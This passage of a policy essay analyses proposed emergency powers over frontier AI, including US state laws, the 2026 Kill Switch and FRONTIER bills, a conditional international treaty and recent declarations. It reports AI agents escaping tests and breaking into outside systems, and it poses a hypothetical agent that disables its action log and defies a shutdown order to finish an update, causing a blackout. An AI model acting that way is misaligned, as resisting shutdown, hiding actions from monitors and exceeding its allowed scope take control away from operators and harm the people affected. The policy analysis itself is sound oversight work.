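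DeepSeek gave this objection some support in December 2024, when it reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.8 million hours of chip time, worth $5.6 million at $2 an hour. SB 1047's thresholds were about 18 times that cost and 30 times the computation V3 used. DeepSeek spent far more in total, including on earlier research and failed experiments, but SB 1047 counted only the computing used to train the model. The law would therefore have missed one of the world's leading models. This does not prove that it would have missed a dangerous one, since nobody showed that V3 could cause harm on the scale the bill was meant to prevent.

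Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly summarise the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no one the power to stop a release.

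SB 53 gives if-then commitments some legal force by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and the law did nothing to prevent this.

New York's RAISE Act also became milder before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 forbade releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban, cut the top fine to $3 million and bring the text close to SB 53. When the law takes effect in January 2027, developers will have to report incidents to an office in the state's financial regulator within 72 hours. Illinois passed a frontier-model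 bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

These laws have little enforcement record to judge them by. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A company that writes its own rules can write them ambiguously, and the attorney general would then have to persuade a court to adopt the stricter reading.

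### Why reports come before powers

A reporting law provides much of what an emergency power would need, although it does not itself let the government stop a model. The option premium includes what companies spend on testing models and recording incidents, and what the state spends on hiring people who can understand the reports. In return, the government gets a monitoring system that it would otherwise have to build during an emergency.

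In the opening worked example, suppose that without compulsory reports the government would detect only four dangers in ten, and that the chance of a false alarm is again 0.1. Even if it acted on every warning, its expected cost would be 24.6, slightly more than the cost of regulating at once. If its willingness to act is only 0.6, the cost is 27.8. Reports that raise detection from 0.4 to 0.8 lower that cost to 23.0, so they are worth 4.8, more than the example's premium of 3. If the government has no power to use, better detection only helps legislators start earlier.

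The state laws are an imperfect way to inform federal officials about when to use an emergency power. California's reports go to the state government, but federal officials are the most likely to restrict a model. A 15-day deadline is also too long for an emergency, since the June order was nearly over after 18 days.

### The bills of July 2026

House members introduced two bipartisan bills on 23 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which he considers necessary to prevent AI from causing "catastrophic harm" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S.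 House of Representatives, 2026), and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was among the cosponsors. Obernolte and Trahan had included much of the bill in a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that sell access to AI systems built with over $100 million of computing, and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year | Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
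| Trigger | One of four listed kinds of incident has occurred | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Decider | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | The commerce secretary, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
| What officials may order | Any proportionate action, from suspending an account to shutting the system down | Suspension or restriction of a model's development, release or internal use |
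| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal |
| Review | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours, decided within five days, and an appeals court petition within 60 days of the order | A hearing in the department, then the courts once the order is final |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation, with each day a separate violation, and up to ten years in prison if wilful |

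The Kill Switch Act's $20 million penalty applies per day. For other breaches, such as failing to maintain a way to shut the system down, the maximum is $2 million a day. The larger penalty comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from a model would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay in fines. It might still obey, because the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine is half as large, but the risk of prison would probably matter more to the executives deciding whether to comply.

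Lieu's bill brings back SB 1047's $100 million threshold, calculated at current cloud prices. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations needs about 69 million chip-hours on chips running at 40 per cent of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The bill would cover this model at $2 an hour, when the computing costs $139 million, but not at $1 an hour, when it costs $69 million. The revenue test could also miss a model released last month, because it earned nothing in the previous calendar year. Homeland Security could read the test as covering all of a company's large models together, or correct the definition in the rules it would have to issue within 90 days and update annually.

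The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold does not depend on prices, but officials could only raise it. The under secretary would have to take account of better algorithms, even though these are a reason to lower it. If another company built a leading model as cheaply as DeepSeek did, Commerce would have to ask Congress for a new law to lower the threshold.

### What counts as an emergency

Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could issue an order only after an AI system had interfered with an instruction to shut it down, hidden what it was doing from a monitor, escaped control, or, through unintended behaviour, killed at least 10 people or done $100 million of economic damage. Officials would not have to predict anything, and the first three conditions can be met before anyone is hurt. However, the order would come too late if the first sign of danger were the disaster itself. Homeland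 Security also couldn't act on a laboratory finding that a model could help make a biological weapon.

The loss-of-control condition is very broad. It includes pursuing any goal that the developer or operator did not intend, which might describe a programming assistant that deletes a file it was told to keep. Orders must be proportionate, so officials could not shut down a major model over a lost file, but they could still claim authority to take some action.

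The FRONTIER Act's trigger concerns future harm. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with weapons that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Because "present" describes the risk rather than the harm, a commerce secretary could argue that any model with a serious flaw qualifies, even if a disaster is years away.

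The FRONTIER Act would still have improved on the June order by requiring the secretary to state the reasons for an order, the criteria for lifting it, and any repair that would solve the problem. It also gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent, and requires that Congress get a copy of each order within three days.

But except for constitutional claims, courts must wait for a final order before they can review the case. After the first order, the developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the department itself conducts, and the department has 30 days to decide. An 18-day suspension like the one in June could therefore begin and end without any judge considering whether the danger was real. The Kill Switch Act lets a company go to an appeals court at once, but an order under it has no expiry date, so it lasts until the company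 wins in court or persuades officials to lift it.

The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would also take effect long before the outside monitoring began. Commerce could issue orders as soon as the bill became law. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier, which would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. However, the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the department licensed the first one. Neither bill sets aside money for the officials who would have to judge the evidence. The FRONTIER Act would charge developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of a register.

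An older Senate bill would apply without anyone having to recognise an emergency. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer takes part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Models would not have to pass the tests, so the bill is mainly a way to obtain information, which the department would use to propose permanent rules to Congress. The government could monitor models well under this arrangement, but it would have no quick way to respond if a test went badly.

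### One incident under four laws

A hypothetical incident shows how these triggers differ. A company trained an AI agent with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of $280 million, and earned $3 billion from it last year. An electricity supplier uses the agent to update software at its substations. One night an engineer orders the agent to shut down. Before shutting down, the agent turns off the log of its actions and finishes the update. Forty thousand homes lose power for three hours, at a cost of $2 million, but nobody is hurt.

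The developer probably has nothing to report under SB 53. Loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury. Deception must be reported only if the model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe, and this agent deceived a customer.

The incident meets three of the Kill Switch Act's four conditions because the agent resisted a shutdown, hid its actions from a monitor and was out of its operator's control. Homeland Security could order the company to suspend the agent at power suppliers the same night if the department knew what had happened, but the company would have 15 days to report the incident. A worldwide shutdown would be hard to defend as proportionate.

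Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report the loss of control within 72 hours of learning about it. It is less clear whether Commerce could then act. A loss of $2 million is far below $1 billion, but the secretary might argue that the same agent could cause a deadly blackout if a hundred suppliers used it during a cold spell. Depending on who held the office, the secretary might suspend the agent on this basis or ask for more evidence. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require no new action if the developer had joined the testing programme.

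The results change if the agent does all this during the company's own test, after engineers connect it to a real substation by mistake. The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws, qualifies only in a controlled environment, and this test was no longer controlled. But the bill sets no such condition for other structured testing, so the company could claim the exemption. The bill therefore might not cover an escape from a test, although its sponsors presented it after one. The FRONTIER Act would cover such an escape, because it has no general exemption for testing and applies to development and internal use.

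Congress could combine the two triggers. A listed incident is easier to establish, so it could justify a restriction of a few days. Congress could then require officials to make a finding of catastrophic risk before extending the restriction, since that finding takes longer and involves more judgement.

### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another broad bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety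 Legislation*, 2026).

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, as *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes. That should help supporters of stronger oversight, although President Trump could still veto a bill.

### Who should hold the power

Developers have an interest in a well-defined emergency power because they may otherwise face a badly defined one. Before the June order, Amodei had already asked for a power to block dangerous releases, with protection against political favouritism. In October, Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage were at stake, and would in effect make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model.

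Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called the draft "autocratic" and accused technology companies of deciding how many deaths are acceptable. The accusation about deaths is partly unfair, because the draft's figures describe how large a danger must be to justify an emergency order, not how many people must die first. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use nearly the same figures. But a model likely to kill 30 people would fall below the threshold, so officials would need another law to act against it.

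Under the FRONTIER Act, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the new procedure. A developer could ask a court to stop any other attempt. This exclusivity is a reasonable protection against favouritism, but it applies only when officials give such a risk as their reason. Lutnick's June letter mentioned foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could cite the same reason to avoid the new procedure.

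As another protection, if the commerce secretary has published methods for judging a model, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them. But the bill doesn't require the secretary to publish any, so a secretary who wanted to favour one company over another could choose not to. Congress could prevent this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

Writing those methods would be difficult. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that nuclear facilities have hazard categories, each with its own safeguards, while AI has no comparable way to tell when a model becomes dangerous. It proposes that federal scientists and security agencies publish such a scale within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Without one, it argues, regulators cannot set requirements and examiners cannot enforce them.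 In *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, Bureau of AI also asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure.

The FRONTIER Act's standard for outside verifiers has the same problem. They must judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. Many people would not accept those odds. Nobody can estimate that probability with any confidence either, and if it were 6 per cent, the expected damage would be $60 billion and the model would fail.

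Early orders should be short and easy to reverse because of these objections, which are only a weak reason to have no power. Officials already restrict models without agreed measurements, and in June they did so without having to give reasons. A group of organisations that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wants the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. In its September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the group argues that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Binding standards would also need measurements, but officials could develop those measurements before an emergency and correct them with experience.

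### Pre-emption as the removal of options

Congress can also reduce the number of governments able to act by pre-empting state law, which stops states from enforcing their own rules on a subject. Each state legislature holds an option to regulate AI, and pre-emption removes that option whether or not the federal government puts anything in its place.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. LawAI says the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". In option terms, it would have taken away the states' right to act until 2035 without giving anyone a new one.

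In December 2025 President Trump, acting without Congress, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each such step since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

The 2026 bills combine federal regulation of AI with pre-emption of state laws. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI opposed that draft but thought a version with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt only state rules on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for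 catastrophic risks, leaving states free to protect children and consumers and to regulate those who use AI. Its pre-emption clause has no expiry date, however. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as the clause's targets.

The case for uniform rules is serious. Developers train one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can in practice set the rules for everyone, including people who can't vote there. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). Obernolte's supporters also want to spare companies from having to meet different audit requirements and deadlines in different states (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill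 to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). State rules are fairly similar so far because New York copied so much from California, but they could diverge much more if all fifty legislatures passed their own.

In the worked example, suppose the federal government would use its power in 40 per cent of real emergencies and 10 per cent of false ones, for an expected cost of 24.6. Suppose three states could also stop a model, each with a 20 per cent chance of acting on a real danger and a 5 per cent chance of acting on a false one. If all four governments decide independently, the chance that at least one acts rises to 69 per cent for a real danger and 23 per cent for a false one, and the expected cost falls to 20.8. The states' options are therefore worth 3.8 in total, so pre-emption is the better choice only if the regulators and extra compliance work cost more than about 1.3 per state.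 In practice, the four governments would probably rely on similar reports and make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller.

The FRONTIER Act would leave part of this arrangement in place. Its pre-emption clause does not mention emergency orders, so a state could probably still create a power to stop a model. In November, California published recommendations that include such a power. State attorneys general could ask for the federal incident reports, but their states could no longer require developers to report anything more.

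The timing of the clause is harder to defend. Pre-emption would begin as soon as the bill became law, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up a system to receive incident reports, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. If the clause displaces SB 53 as the bill's sponsors intend, California would lose its reports months before the federal ones began. Congress could avoid the gap by pre-empting each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect. It could also let the state laws take effect again if a later administration stopped collecting the reports, as the Trump administration did with Biden's rule.

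## Conditional treaties and pledges between states

American officials can make a company in California withdraw a model, but they have no such authority over a company in Hangzhou. A government that stops a dangerous project at home may only give a foreign rival the lead, and ministers will consider this before they act. Under a conditional treaty, rival states would promise in advance to stop together if a stated danger appeared. Researchers have proposed such a treaty, but by December 2026 no government had signed it or anything like it.

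### What the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require

*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers published in *Science* in 2024, called for government policies that would tighten automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. Governments would also prepare to license the most capable systems and to halt their development if worrying capabilities appeared. Companies would make if-then commitments to cover the time until the laws were ready. The paper dealt mostly with national institutions, which leaves open what to do if a rival country continues development.

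Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, extend the idea to a treaty, which would have to include the United States and China to be effective. Most of its duties would begin at once. Each state would require audits of any model trained above a compute threshold, and of its developer's security and management. Cloud companies would verify their customers' identities and report how much computing each customer uses. The rules would ideally cover both military and civilian models.

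The treaty sets no figure for the threshold. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test frontier models in Britain, the United States and elsewhere, would choose and revise it. Scholefield and colleagues review other proposals for international agreements, which put the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded all of those figures except the highest.

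Crossing the compute threshold would lead only to oversight. The institutes would test models during training, with access to their inner workings. If they found that a model posed an "unacceptable risk", whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the states would have to make sure that development paused.

Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but they make the pause depend on a finding that it is unacceptable. With current tests, an institute will often be unable to establish either. Anthropic's ASL-3 rule required safeguards if the company could not rule out the danger. A treaty that required a pause on the same basis would be much stronger, but it would also halt more harmless models, and governments would be less likely to sign it.

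"Unacceptable" also needs a definition. The institutes could ask developers to show that the risk is below a stated number, as nuclear regulators do. The US goal for new reactors is a risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. If a hundred AI models each just met that figure for loss of control, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing control of at least one would be about 1 per cent a year. Many people would consider that far too high, and nobody can yet measure such a risk.

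It is also unclear whose institute would judge. A state may let only its own institute examine its most sensitive models, so Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to accept one another's results. Each government would then largely be judging its own leading companies. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. Even close allies can lose access. In June 2026 the American export-control order interrupted the British institute's tests of Anthropic's models.

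States outside the treaty would have no obligations under it, and the draft does not specify how members should treat them. Robert Trager and colleagues had earlier proposed that an international body certify countries, and that certified countries be required to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives, but include neither in their list of provisions. Trade restrictions would put pressure on a country that wants to sell AI abroad, but would have little effect on one that wants a powerful model for its own army.

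### Disputed findings

In June 2026 Anthropic disputed the Commerce Department's finding but switched its models off within hours, because the department could seek criminal penalties. No one could threaten the United States or China with such penalties. A state that disagreed with a finding could ignore it, and the state with the most advanced model would have the most reason to disagree.

Suppose continuing a project brings each of two states 10 in economic benefits and shifts 30 in strategic advantage from the follower to the leader. Continuing also has a probability p of causing a disaster in which each state loses 100.

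| | Net benefit of continuing, without a disaster | Expected loss from a disaster | Prefers a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 40 | 100p | If p is above 40 per cent |
| Follower | −20 | 100p | Always |
| Both together | 20 | 200p | If p is above 10 per cent |

If the true probability is 25 per cent, a halt is best for the two states together, but the leader is better off denying the danger. If the probability is zero, the follower still gains by reporting a danger. Each government therefore has reason to distrust the other's tests, even if both institutes are honest.

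The two governments could reduce this problem by choosing the test before either knows who will fail it. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests starting with the evidence that would persuade sceptical policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, and then working back to a more practical test. That test would have to be quick, since a trial like the one in 2025 takes months.

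The treaty could also make halting the default. A pause would begin when a member complained and continue unless the others voted to end it, like the "snapback" of sanctions in the Iran nuclear deal. The leader could not then block a halt by withholding its agreement. But the follower could call one for competitive reasons, so the complaint would have to meet some standard of evidence, and the members would again disagree, this time over that standard.

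### The fear of cheating

As in the game between two companies, halting makes sense for a state only if it is fairly sure that its rival will halt too. If it later suspects the rival of running a secret project, it may prefer to restart first. A state that guesses wrong may fear for its survival, whereas a company would lose customers.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider an extreme form of that fear. If foreign governments believed that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power through AI, they might attack before it did, even at some risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure them that it would not use such power to threaten their existence. This is a promise about using AI, whereas the treaty is a promise not to build it, but both are hard to believe for similar reasons.

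A state's commitment is credible if the other side believes the state will keep it. One obstacle is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that seems large when states sign an agreement may later seem trivial beside what a state could gain by breaking it. A fine of $100 billion, for example, would not deter a government that expected AI to make its economy several times larger. Another obstacle, the type shift problem, is that governments change. The president who signs a treaty may not be the one who has to obey it, and even the same president may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach.

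Leaders often make promises in public so that breaking them will be embarrassing, which scholars of international relations call tying hands. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to break its word. For a treaty on training, the equivalent might be chips that cannot run a very large job without permission from both governments, though nobody has such chips in place today.

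Reassurance is easier if the rival is uncertain about the threat. Suppose the rival sees a 30 per cent chance that AI can bring overwhelming power, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The combined probability is 6 per cent. If the rival would attack at anything above 5 per cent, the United States needs only to lower the rival's last estimate from 40 to about 33 per cent. If the rival were certain that AI can bring such power and that the United States would get it first, the United States would have to lower that estimate to 5 per cent.

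Patell and Guest therefore think restraint may be more feasible than it first appears. However, a conditional treaty requires restraint at the worst moment. Once a model is found to be dangerously capable, every government learns that such capability is possible and who has it. This removes much of the uncertainty that made the promise of restraint easy to believe.

### Verification before the trigger

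States would need to work out how to check on each other before a finding was made. Scholefield and colleagues list four kinds of verification, from the least to the most feasible: devices built into chips, inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial intelligence. The more feasible methods provide less of the necessary information. Customs records can show that a country imported 100,000 chips, and infrared images can show that a data centre is running, but neither can show whether the chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

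Inspectors could find out more, but only if they visited during a run. In the earlier example of counting computation, ten thousand chips took about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so a hundred thousand would perform 10²⁶ in the same time. If inspectors visit every 90 days, the chance that a visit falls within a given 29-day run is about one in three.

Deterring a cheat at those odds requires a very large penalty. Suppose a secret model is worth 30 to the state that builds it, and discovery wipes out the gain. The penalty for being caught would have to exceed 60 to make cheating a loss on average. If inspectors caught nine cheats in ten, a penalty of 4 would be enough. The proposed treaty contains no penalty, so it depends heavily on good detection.

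Chips that kept a reliable record of their work would let inspectors check what a data centre had done months earlier. Such mechanisms need more research, and governments might have to modify or replace chips already in use. This work is a large part of the treaty's premium. States that signed first and left verification for later would hold an option they could not safely exercise, because none would know whether the others had stopped.

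### A smaller request than a ban

The main argument for a conditional treaty is that it requires less of states today than an immediate ban on frontier development, which Winter and Bullock thought had no realistic chance of adoption soon. Under a conditional treaty, developers could keep building models until the institutes found an unacceptable risk, and countries that disagreed about the danger could still sign.

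If stopping costs a country 100 and audits and inspections cost 3, a government that sees a 5 per cent chance of the trigger being met would expect the conditional treaty to cost it 8, compared with 100 for a ban. A government that puts the chance at 90 per cent would expect a cost of 93, only slightly less than for a ban. The proposal therefore appeals most to governments that doubt the trigger will be met, whose signatures are the hardest to get. But governments that sign because they never expect to stop are also likely to dispute a finding that they must.

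The treaty would require more of governments than of companies. For it to work, the United States and China would have to let outsiders learn a good deal about their largest data centres, including military ones, well before any halt. A ban would need much the same inspections, so the treaty's advantage over a ban is that it lets research continue.

Critics object that the treaty would let states race until their AI is almost dangerous and trust that they could stop there. Tests may not show when they have reached that point, especially if a new model is much more capable than the last. A conditional halt also preserves whatever lead exists when it begins, which gives each country a reason to hurry to get ahead before then. By that time it would have the chips, the staff and probably an almost finished model, so it could break the agreement quickly.

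The margin would shrink even if everyone obeyed, because the treaty would pause the development of models but not research into better algorithms. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed earlier for the EU's threshold, a limit set at a tenth of the computation needed for a dangerous system would stop preventing one after about two years. The institutes would therefore have to keep lowering their threshold, and governments would have to keep accepting the reductions.

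These are good reasons to set the trigger well below the point of danger and to build the inspection system before models get near it. They are weaker reasons to campaign instead for a ban that the leading states will not sign. An early ban would leave a wider margin, but it would also need frequent revision and reliable inspectors. A lower trigger would make the conditional treaty more like a ban, and the treaty would lose some of its appeal to sceptics.

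Scholefield and colleagues concede that the public and politicians may respond only to concrete harm, and recommend mandatory incident reports partly to build support. In 2026, AI agents caused serious incidents when they escaped from tests and broke into outside systems. Governments responded with several joint statements.

### What states had agreed by December 2026

The leaders of Norway and Finland organised an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published on 21 September with signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. On 9 November several governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by Emmanuel Macron. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres,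 urged states to develop a framework within a year. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office.

| | Trigger | Monitor | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | "Capability thresholds", not defined | A possible future institution | None yet; the institution would convene states |
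| Paris Call | None | National authorities and independent evaluators | Developers must build ways to shut models down, with no rule on when to use them |
| UN call | None | Independent oversight, not yet designed | None |
| Manchester Compact | None so far | Independent experts | None so far |

The September appeal comes closest to a conditional agreement. Its signatories want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a threshold. A meeting would be a much weaker response than a halt, but it would at least oblige governments to discuss the same evidence at the same time. Governments would first have to create the institution and define the thresholds.

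The Paris Call has more detail and more promises. The full text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments (six in the first copies), including those of France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and work towards a common framework for managing risk. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They will also install fail-safe mechanisms that can stop a model during training or internal use, which would make any later order to halt easier to carry out.

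The signatories of the Paris Call agreed no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The declaration commits them to obey strict safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a country with weak standards would have little to enforce. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the copy in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word. The difference has little practical effect because the agreement gives states no way to check one another. For incidents, the signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but they set no deadline for reports and leave open whether a joint "cooperation mechanism" is needed.

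Guterres's call is only a request, and diplomats face no consequence if they miss its one-year deadline. According to AFP's report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), the suggested starting point is agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

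The UN could be more useful in settling disputes over evidence. Speaking to the Security Council the next day, Guterres called for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and said that the UN's new scientific panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A government would find it harder to dismiss the panel's findings than those of a rival's institute. The panel would need access to unreleased models to make such findings, which developers and their governments have not promised.

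The Manchester Compact has no text yet. Burnham wants countries to agree that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should report risks and incidents, that independent experts should check their work, and that AI should serve the public good. Burnham warned of a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Negotiators could turn that into a trigger by stating how much AI research AI would have to do by itself, and what governments would then have to stop. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, some of which could not otherwise judge a frontier model.

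The G20 has a clear advantage over the earlier groups because both the United States and China belong to it. Neither signed the September appeal or the Paris Call, although US treasury secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussions. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, report that the leaders behind the September appeal considered Washington reluctant to address the risks. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said that, in President Trump's view, only beating China matters. A government with this view has little reason to accept a trigger that could stop it while it is ahead.

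## Standby powers outside AI and whether they were used

Hardly any AI power or commitment has existed long enough to show what people do when its trigger condition is met. Standby powers in other fields have longer histories. US regulators must act against a bank as its capital falls, and banking authorities in many countries can make banks build up extra capital, then lift that requirement in a crisis. In 2010 Congress created a board to limit the growth of spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. EU governments can protect a whole group of refugees at once, and the parties to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran could bring back UN sanctions.

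| | Trigger | Decider | If nobody acts | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt corrective action (US, 1991) | A bank's capital falls below fixed ratios | Bank regulators | They break the law, which requires them to act | 569 banks crossed a threshold between 2006 and 2010, often too late to prevent losses |
| Countercyclical capital buffer (2010) | An authority's judgement of the risks | The same authority | The buffer stays where it is | Most places that had one cut it in 2020 |
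| Independent Payment Advisory Board (US, 2010) | Medicare spending per person grows faster than a target | A board of 15 | The health secretary proposes the cuts | Never had members, repealed in 2018 |
| Temporary Protection Directive (EU, 2001) | A "mass influx" of displaced people | EU governments, by a weighted majority | Refugees apply for asylum one by one | Unused until March 2022 |
| Iran sanctions snapback (UN, 2015) | "Significant non-performance" of the deal | Any party that complains | After a complaint, sanctions return | Sanctions returned in September 2025 |

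The five cases chosen here are useful for seeing how a standby power can fail and which features of its design made a difference. They cannot be used to calculate how often governments use such powers. They are well documented partly because people fought over them, while a power that was never needed attracts little study.

### Gold mines and the cost of changing course

Private companies offer a simpler test of option theory. In *When are real options exercised?*, Moel and Tufano (1999) followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. A mine's owner can shut it when gold is cheap and reopen it later, but both steps cost money, so the theory predicts that owners will hesitate to do either. For example, an owner with running costs of $300 an ounce might keep an open mine running until the gold price fell to $260, but leave a closed mine shut until the price reached $350.

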